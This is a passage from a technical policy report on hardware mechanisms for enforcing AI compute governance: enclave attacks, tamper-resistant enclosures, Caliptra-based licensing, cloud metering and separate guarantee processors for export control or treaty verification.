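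A third attack, TEE.fail, followed in October 2025 and defeated the latest protections from Intel, AMD and Nvidia. *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (Schneier, 2025) describes it as cheap and simple. It takes about three minutes and requires control of the server's operating system, which a data centre operator already has.

TEE.fail extracted attestation keys from fully updated machines. Someone with these keys could run GPU work outside the protected environment and still pass Nvidia's attestation, so a regulator would have received valid attestations for unprotected work.

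*TEE Anchor* (2026) traces TEE.fail and Battering RAM to the way current processors encrypt memory, which only a hardware change can fix. It adds that tightly guarded data centres resist these attacks better, because the attacker has to install a device in the server. This security protects a cloud company's customers from intruders, but it doesn't help a regulator if the company itself installs the device.

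Some attacks need only software. *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026) describes one that extracted the root attestation secret from one generation of AMD server processors. Anyone with that secret can also derive the keys for newer firmware, so a report showing up-to-date firmware no longer proves that the machine is running it. Caliptra's device secret plays a similar role.

The attacks on memory would not work directly against Caliptra's keys, which stay in a key vault inside the chip, but they would threaten any governance scheme that kept a usage total or licence balance in the server's main memory. Designers of new schemes still often don't try to defend against such attacks. *PAL*M* (2026), for example, which proposes attestation for large AI models, treats attacks on memory connections and physical swapping of GPUs as out of scope.

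### Seals, enclosures and inspections

O'Gara and colleagues call a device tamper-proof only if no relevant attacker has the skill and money to tamper with it. A device is tamper-resistant if tampering with it is too expensive for some attackers but not all. Other defences are meant to reveal an attack or limit what the attacker gains if someone does get in.

| Defence | Effect of tampering | What the defence needs |
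|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident seal or packaging | An inspector can see the damage later | Access to the chip and a penalty for tampering |
| Tamper-responsive enclosure | Sensors trigger a circuit that wipes keys or disables the chip | Power for the sensors at all times |
| Enclosure that generates a key | Damage changes the key, so the chip can't decrypt its data | Measurements of the enclosure at each start-up |
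| Random inspection | Inspectors find missing or altered chips | A register of chips and access to every site |

Seals are the easiest protection to introduce. Scher and Thiergart rate tamper-evident chips as highly feasible, with one to five years of development, and put video surveillance in the same category. Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough for verification if nobody could tamper with many devices undetected.

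Limits on future use need more than that, because a government could expel the inspectors, break the seals and use the chips without restriction. To prevent this, the enclosure would have to disable each chip before the attacker could remove the limit. The same applies to secret data centres that inspectors never visit. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* notes that tamper-proof chips that block forbidden work would cover such sites but face major technical challenges.

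Responsive enclosures have protected small cryptographic processors for more than 20 years. Some contain a fine mesh of conductors, with sensors that detect any break in it. IBM and Private Machines sell devices certified to level 4 of FIPS 140-3, the highest physical security level in the US government's standard for cryptographic hardware. Petrie and colleagues conclude from public research that the best enclosures are very difficult to defeat, but they could not establish whether a state could defeat them or how much each device would cost.

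Accelerators are harder to enclose than cryptographic processors because they produce much more heat and need many fast connections. Petrie and colleagues estimate the effect of cooling a 700-watt chip of 820 square millimetres through a copper wall 2 centimetres thick:

```
temperature difference = power × thickness / (conductivity × area)
                       = 700 × 0.02 / (401 × 0.00082)
                       = about 43 °C
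```

If cooling kept the outside at 20 °C, the chip would run at about 63 °C, which is acceptable. Doubling the power over the same area would raise the chip's temperature to about 105 °C. Petrie and colleagues also suggest liquid cooling inside the enclosure, with a heat exchanger at its boundary.

The sensors need a battery so that they keep working when the chip is unplugged. The enclosure has to treat a loss of battery power as an attack, because otherwise an attacker could wait for the battery to run down. Chips might then disable themselves after a long time in storage.

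False alarms would be expensive too. If one enclosure in 1,000 triggered by mistake each year, an operator with 100,000 accelerators would lose 100 a year. Someone who learned to trigger the response remotely could destroy far more. Enclosures also make it harder to repair GPUs, which fail often.

Caliptra could supply only part of a tamper response. A chip maker could connect tamper sensors to the signal that puts Caliptra into its debugging state, but the chip would recover its identity after a power cycle. Wiping the seed in the fuses would end that identity for good but leave the arithmetic units working. Petrie and colleagues suggest spreading thousands or millions of write-once memory bits through the accelerator, each of which would permanently disable a nearby circuit. They call for further research on whether an attacker could repair these bits quickly with automated equipment.

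### When imperfect protection is enough

Petrie and colleagues also propose an easier goal than perfect protection, which is to make tampering cost more per chip than it is worth. At the speed used in the metering example, a training run of 10^26 operations takes about 7,900 H100s a full year. Suppose each chip costs $30,000, each attack costs $20,000, and half the attacks ruin the chip:

```
cost per usable chip = ($30,000 + $20,000) / 0.5 = $100,000
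cost of 7,900 chips  = $790 million
```

The same number of untouched chips would cost $237 million. A smuggler would probably be deterred, but a government that considered AI vital to its security might pay.

The argument depends on the cost of repeating an attack, which can be much lower than the cost of developing it. If a laboratory spent $50 million on a method that then cost $100 per chip, the total would average only about $6,400 per chip across the 7,900 chips. At three minutes per machine, as with TEE.fail, one technician could treat 7,900 machines in about ten working weeks. Skilled manual work on thousands of devices is not an obstacle in itself, either. O'Gara and colleagues cite 2023 reports of assembly lines that converted consumer graphics cards for AI use in data centres.

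Large-scale tampering is also easier to detect. If a holder has altered 1,000 of 10,000 chips, an inspector who examines 44 at random has a 99% chance of finding at least one, assuming the inspector always recognises tampering. If the inspector recognises it only half the time, they must examine 90 chips to have the same chance. But if the holder has altered only ten chips, examining 44 gives a chance of about 4%. Inspections therefore suit rules about large training runs better than rules meant to keep a model secret, which a single altered chip could break.

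Per-chip secrets force an attacker to start again with each chip, unless the attacker finds a firmware flaw that works on every chip of the same design. Enclosing several accelerators together also weakens the protection, because it spreads the cost of one attack across all of them. A single enclosure around the 72 GPUs of an Nvidia NVL72 system would be simpler to design than 72 small ones, but a $20,000 attack on it would cost only about $280 per GPU.

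O'Gara and colleagues suggest that replacing chips frequently could limit the damage from tampering. They assume that accelerators last about three years and that manufacturers fix known weaknesses in each new generation, so attackers would have to start over with each one. Using several designs would also limit how many chips one successful method could affect. But chips already sold would keep their weaknesses, and enough of them could still train a powerful model.

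## Ways of adding enforcement and what each requires changing

How soon an enforcement mechanism could arrive matters as well as how strong it is, because existing accelerators will keep computing while engineers work on better ones. Enforcement could be added in five ways. An outside party can withhold something valuable from a chip that fails a check. Manufacturers can update the firmware on existing chips. In a chip with Caliptra's subsystem, the second processor (the MCU) and the GO wires can hold back the accelerator's firmware. The next chip revision can connect a security block to the accelerator's clocks, power or links. Finally, a separate processor and enclosure can surround an unmodified accelerator.

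| Where enforcement goes | What changes | Functions | Holder it could restrain | Time needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside party | Services only | Penalties for failed attestation or location checks | A company that depends on the outside party | Cloud companies already refuse service, according to Ansari |
| Firmware update | Firmware on existing chips | Licensing, rough metering, replies to location checks | A company that fears being caught | Up to a year in Petrie's best case |
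| GO wire | MCU firmware and a reset circuit | A licence check at start-up | A smuggler without a laboratory | No published estimate; a new chip revision if the reset circuit is missing |
| New wires | Chip layout | Licensing that can stop a running chip, speed and connection limits, metering | A well-funded holder, if the chip also resists physical attack | 3.7 to 7.9 years to displace older chips, according to Petrie and Aarne |
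| Separate processor and enclosure | Network card, board or package | All four functions, including rules about workloads | A state that fears being caught; an openly hostile one only with a proven tamper response | 2 to 4 years if the parts fit easily, according to Petrie and Aarne |

### Which accelerators contain Caliptra

The GO wire exists only in chips with Caliptra 2.x in subsystem mode, and public documents don't reliably show which chips those are. CHIPS Alliance's introductory slides give a date for each version but don't list any product that contains one. SemiAnalysis's *Caliptra – First Open-Source Silicon Going Into All Datacenter Chips*, a newsletter article about the 2022 launch, reports that Google and Microsoft aimed to put Caliptra in their own chips in 2024, with AMD following soon after. After talking to engineers, SemiAnalysis also expected Google and Microsoft to require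 it in all the processors, network chips and storage controllers they buy. These plans and expectations don't establish what the companies shipped.

The H100 has Nvidia's own root of trust. Ansari describes keys fused into the GPU at manufacture, a start-up check for signed firmware, and attestation reports that the server's processor verifies. *Near-Term Enforcement of AI Chip Export Controls* (Petrie, 2024) quotes a product brief for one model, the H100 NVL, in which a device called the CEC checks the GPU's firmware before the GPU can boot from it.

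Subsystem mode is probably rare in the accelerators now in use. Caliptra 1.x offers only passive mode, and version 2.0 dates only from April 2025. Petrie and Aarne cite reports that a major change to an Nvidia design takes about three years from design to rollout. At that pace, a design based on the finished 2.0 release would reach buyers around 2028. The founding companies could have moved faster by building early versions into their chips while still writing the specification.

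A regulator would have to ask each manufacturer which version and mode a chip uses and what its GO wires control. The name on a chip's certificates wouldn't identify the version, because CHIPS Alliance's specification for version 2.1 still includes "Caliptra 1.0" in that name. The firmware hashes would identify the version but not the wiring.

### Refusing service from outside

An attestation report has an effect only when someone acts on it, and that person has leverage only if they control something the chip's holder wants. For example, a developer that lets other companies run its model in their data centres can have its server send the model's decryption key only to accelerators that pass attestation. This works with Caliptra or Nvidia's root of trust, provided the accelerator also has a protected mode that stops its operator from copying the decrypted model.

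If the server sends the key only at start-up, a chip that later breaks the rules can keep running the model until it loses power. The developer could instead issue keys that last an hour. Protected software on the accelerator would then have to erase the model whenever a renewal failed.

Cloud companies can refuse service in a similar way. Ansari rates this as deployable now, since providers already suspend accounts and restrict access to accelerators. Ansari also cites Egan and Heim's proposal that providers add up each customer's chip-hours, with warnings at set fractions of a regulatory threshold. The provider wouldn't have to look at the customer's data or code.

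At the speed used in the metering example, the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations corresponds to about 7 million H100-hours. A provider that set its warning at half the threshold would notice a customer who used 3.5 million hours. But a customer who split a 7-million-hour run evenly among three providers would use only about 2.3 million hours at each, so none would notice unless they compared records.

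Manufacturers could also withhold firmware updates, but that would be a weak penalty because a holder exploiting a flaw in old firmware doesn't want the update that fixes it. Refusing to sell the holder more chips would be a stronger penalty, but only if the holder plans to buy more.

The outside party could also ask for evidence about the work itself. Petrie and Aarne describe software from Mithril Security and EQTY Lab meant to produce a credible record of how a model was trained. EQTY Lab's version uses keys in the server's CPU and GPU to sign a record of the code and data. The signatures make the record hard to falsify, but the developer can still run other software that keeps no record. Petrie and Aarne suggest combining such records with licensing firmware, so that a chip gets its next licence only after auditors receive satisfactory evidence.

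None of this applies to anyone who has their own chips, models and data centre. Ansari notes that customers can also move to providers in less regulated countries.

### Updating existing chips

The quickest way to make a chip enforce a rule itself is to add licensing firmware, which Petrie thinks suitable chips could have within a year. Petrie expects this to be simpler than the limits on cryptocurrency mining that Nvidia introduced in 2021, because licensing firmware doesn't have to distinguish one kind of computation from another.

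A company other than the accelerator's designer might be able to write the update. Petrie and Aarne point out that several manufacturers supply the parts on an accelerator, and many of those parts have their own firmware. For example, the maker of a network card might cap traffic between groups of chips, although its firmware couldn't stop the accelerator from computing.

On a chip with Caliptra in passive mode, attestation could show whether the owner had installed the update, but Caliptra could not restrict the chip if the licensing firmware failed.

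Firmware is also vulnerable to weaknesses in the hardware that checks it. Petrie and Aarne describe a fault-injection attack that can make an unprotected chip's signature check pass for altered firmware.

Work on firmware licensing would still be useful once better hardware arrived. Petrie proposes using the same licence format for firmware and hardware, so that the licensing authority and its approval process could stay the same. Petrie expects a hardware version to take two to four years, and in the meantime firmware could cover some of the chips companies are buying now. O'Gara and colleagues warn that the stock of accelerators without any such mechanism grows with every year of delay.

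### A licence that controls the GO wire

O'Gara and colleagues call secure boot "an extreme form of throttling action", because a chip without authentic firmware doesn't start at all. A chip maker could enforce licensing the same way, by preventing a chip from starting.

Suppose an accelerator has Caliptra in subsystem mode, and its designer has connected a GO wire to a circuit that holds the accelerator's main controller in reset. The chip maker adds licence-checking code and the licensing authority's public key to the MCU's firmware. The accelerator would then start as follows:

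| Step | What happens | Does the specification provide it? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Caliptra checks its own firmware, the manifest and the MCU's firmware, which includes the licence code | Yes |
| 2 | The MCU loads the accelerator's firmware, and the reset circuit stops the controller from running it | The circuit is optional, and the chip designer has to build it |
| 3 | The MCU gets a random number from Caliptra and sends out a signed licence request containing it | Caliptra can supply the number and the signature; the request code is new |
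| 4 | The owner obtains a licence from the authority and loads it onto the chip | No |
| 5 | Caliptra checks the authority's signature for the MCU | Yes, as a general service |
| 6 | The MCU compares the identity and random number in the licence with its own | No |
| 7 | The MCU asks Caliptra to authorise the accelerator's firmware; Caliptra finds its hash in the manifest and turns on the GO wire | Yes |
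| 8 | The reset circuit releases the controller, and the accelerator starts | The designer's circuit does this |

The weakness lies between steps 6 and 7. Caliptra turns on the wire because the accelerator firmware's hash is in the manifest, without checking for a licence. Only the MCU's firmware enforces the licence requirement, by waiting for a licence before it requests authorisation. An attacker who exploited a flaw in the MCU's firmware could skip the wait, and Caliptra would still authorise the genuine accelerator firmware.

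To close this gap, Caliptra's own firmware would have to check the licence and keep that wire off without one. The change might be small, but it would depart from the specification, and the chip would no longer contain standard Caliptra firmware.

A cruder scheme would need no new code in Caliptra. If the seller burned the hash of the authority's key into the owner fuses, the authority could sign the manifest and issue a new one every month with a higher version number. CHIPS Alliance sets aside 128 fuse bits to record the lowest manifest version a chip will accept, enough for more than ten years of monthly updates.

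But the manifest identifies firmware, not a particular chip, so one leaked manifest would work on every chip with the same keys and firmware. The chip would also keep accepting an old manifest until something raised the counter in its fuses. The holder has no reason to raise it, so the MCU's firmware would have to do so automatically.

In both schemes, the licence matters only at start-up, because Caliptra has no function that turns a GO wire off when a licence expires. The accelerator would keep working until its next reset, so an operator without a new licence would try to avoid resets.

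A check at start-up could still hinder smuggling. Smugglers normally have to unplug a chip to ship it. If each licence were tied to a fresh random number at start-up, the chip would need a new licence when it arrived, and the authority could demand a location check before issuing one. Smugglers might keep a few servers running on batteries during the journey, but that would be hard to do with thousands.

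The MCU could stop a chip that stays where it is by counting down the licence and resetting the accelerator when time ran out. It would need control of the accelerator's reset and a clock that the holder couldn't slow. Caliptra's own timers wouldn't be safe to use because, according to CHIPS Alliance's hardware specification, the surrounding chip sets the frequency they are supposed to run at. If the stated frequency were 1 gigahertz but the timer ran at 500 megahertz, a 30-day licence would last 60 days.

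### The rule against changing Caliptra

A chip maker can use the Caliptra trademark for the subsystem only if it leaves the main components unchanged. CHIPS Alliance lists these as Caliptra itself, the life-cycle and fuse controllers, the interface that receives firmware at start-up, and the MCU's hardware. The project's open-source licence lets a company modify the code, but the company would lose the right to use the trademark. Verifiers would also see unfamiliar firmware hashes, and the published audits would not cover the changes.

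The rule still allows additions. Chip makers write the MCU's firmware, and CHIPS Alliance offers them a development kit whose operating system isolates ordinary programs from its core. Licence-checking code could be one of those programs. Chip makers may also add their own clock generators, mailboxes and firewalls around the subsystem.

The founders adopted this approach to keep extra features out of Caliptra. AMD's Hemaprabhu Jayanna told the launch audience that "Caliptra is not a landing pad for vendor 'value adds'", according to SemiAnalysis. Microsoft's Bryan Kelly argued that good security technologies often weaken as managers put other things inside the protected boundary. A licence check inside Caliptra would be such an addition, and a bug in it could endanger the keys that protect customers' data.

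The founding companies could still add a check to the standard version. The change would need three-quarters of their votes, so if each of the four has one vote, any two could block it, but Nvidia alone could not.

A designer could also strengthen the GO-wire scheme without changing Caliptra. The reset circuit could require two signals, one from Caliptra's GO wire and another from a small, separate licence block. An attacker who controlled the MCU's firmware could obtain the first signal but would still need a valid licence for the second. This would require changing the chip's layout.

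### Adding wires in the next chip revision

Designers who are already changing the layout can also connect the licence block to circuits that affect a running accelerator. Caliptra has similar controls, but they act on Caliptra itself. It can turn off most of its clocks when its processor is idle, and a watchdog timer can reset that processor if its firmware hangs.

Enforcement should make the accelerator's full speed depend on a continuing signal. For example, its clock generator could slow down unless the licence block renews its permission every second. An attacker who cut the wire or crashed the licence block would then get a slow chip instead of an unrestricted one.

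The fallback speed could be very low. Ansari mentions a RAND scheme in which an unlicensed GPU drops to 1% of its normal performance.

A connection to the link circuits would let the block enforce a limit on cluster size, and a protected connection from the accelerator's counters would let it meter usage. Both connections would carry only simple signals, so the block couldn't use them to identify what kind of model the chip was training.

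Putting everything on one chip also improves security. Petrie and Aarne note that signals are much harder to alter when they never leave the chip. The same manufacturing step would produce both the accelerator and its security part, so smugglers would find it harder to divert one without the other.

A laboratory might still bypass a single wire by using a focused ion beam, which can remove or deposit material on a finished chip. O'Gara and colleagues report that these tools are getting cheaper. Petrie's embedded off-switches avoid this problem by spreading the licence check across thousands of blocks, but they require much deeper changes to the accelerator.

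The main drawback is the delay. Petrie and Aarne roughly estimate that a change would take one to four years to reach all leading accelerator designs. Using figures from the research group Epoch AI, they add 2.7 to 3.9 years for the new chips to make the older generation useless for frontier development:

```
shortest: 1 + 2.7 = 3.7 years
longest:  4 + 3.9 = 7.9 years
```

If manufacturers started the changeover in January 2027, it would finish between September 2030 and late 2034. It would take longer if the total computing power of installed chips grew more slowly than Petrie and Aarne assumed, because older chips would remain competitive. For this reason, O'Gara and colleagues consider major redesigns less promising and place particular value on mechanisms that can be added to existing accelerators.

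### Putting a separate processor around the accelerator

A guarantee processor on a separate chip could work with accelerators that don't contain Caliptra. Petrie and Aarne think this may be especially important for an agreement that includes countries barred from buying Nvidia's newest chips, because the agreement would have to cover whatever accelerators those countries already use.

Petrie and Aarne prefer to put the guarantee processor in the network card, but they also consider easier locations. Each tray in Nvidia's NVL72 system has eight storage drive slots, and a guarantee processor in an unused slot could read the GPUs' memory. Nvidia supports this kind of access by other companies' devices, but its confidential computing mode blocked it when Petrie and Aarne wrote in April 2025. Nvidia might have to change that mode before operators could use it alongside a guarantee processor in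 a drive slot.

The server's management module would be simpler to replace because it plugs in like a card, and it can already read the board's power use. But the accelerator's main data doesn't pass through it, so an attacker could more easily feed it false readings.

Future memory chips may be a better place for a guarantee processor. Samsung and SK Hynix are trying to add processors to the high-bandwidth memory that accelerators use. A guarantee processor there could read a model's data directly and check some of the calculations, and its design would be easier to reuse across accelerator brands.

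Petrie and Aarne outline a development programme costing $10 million to $100 million, with these estimates of the labour:

| Part of the programme | Person-years |
|---|---|
| Tamper-evident enclosure | 2–10 |
| Study of existing processors and design of a new guarantee processor | 12–44 |
| System for recording and checking each operation | About 24 |
| Automated checks of whether a workload follows the rules | 14 or more |
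| Total | 52–92 or more |

The total excludes the work of combining the parts. If the parts fit existing hardware easily, Petrie and Aarne expect deployment within two to four years. Otherwise, deployment would have to wait until accelerator makers include the mechanism in their own designs. Scher and Thiergart are somewhat more optimistic about one version. They think engineers could design and test it in less than two years and then add it to existing chips.

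An unchanged accelerator will keep working after someone removes its guarantee processor. Enforcement against an openly hostile state therefore still depends on an enclosure that disables the accelerator before anyone can remove the processor.

O'Gara and colleagues describe tamper responses that don't depend on circuits inside the accelerator. In one, a capacitor in the enclosure would ignite a thin layer of reactive particles on the chip's surface. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute*, Petrie and colleagues keep the tamper response separate from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely. Data centre operators would still have to accept a destructive device on every accelerator, which would be much easier to require in a treaty or an export contract than to sell as a product.

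### When to extend Caliptra and when to build something new

The strongest reason to extend Caliptra is that chip makers already have commercial reasons to include it. If Google and Microsoft do require it from their suppliers, manufacturers will set up the key generation, factory certificates and firmware signing that licensing also needs. A government would then ask for additions to an existing security system. An independent laboratory could examine the shared design once, then concentrate on each chip's own circuits.

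This approach suits export licensing particularly well because the seller can install the necessary keys before shipment, and the rule only has to set whether a chip may run and how fast. Licence code in the MCU, a second signal from a separate block and a connection to the accelerator's clock would provide most of what is needed without changing Caliptra. The licence block would still need protected memory or a fresh nonce at each start-up, and the whole chip would need testing against physical attack.

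A purpose-built processor makes more sense for an agreement between rival states. Such an agreement may depend on what the accelerators are training, which Caliptra can't observe. It would also have to cover chips from manufacturers that don't use Caliptra. Four American companies control Caliptra's standard design, and another government might not accept that design as the basis for a treaty even if its experts could read all the code.

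Petrie and Aarne suggest ways to make a new processor easier for such governments to trust. Inspectors could compare physical scans of randomly chosen chips with the published design. The system could also use three guarantee processors from different manufacturers and act on a result only when at least two agree on it. A backdoor in one would then not be enough to approve forbidden work, although Petrie and Aarne warn that extra processors may give a saboteur more ways to interfere with the accelerator.

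Governments that wanted both could begin with export licences on existing chips while they developed the treaty hardware. The licensing authority would gain experience with lost keys, failed renewals and disputes over refusals before a treaty depended on licensing. But a rival state might hesitate to join a scheme that began as a way to restrict its chip supply. The later system would therefore probably need a different authority, even if it kept the same licence format.
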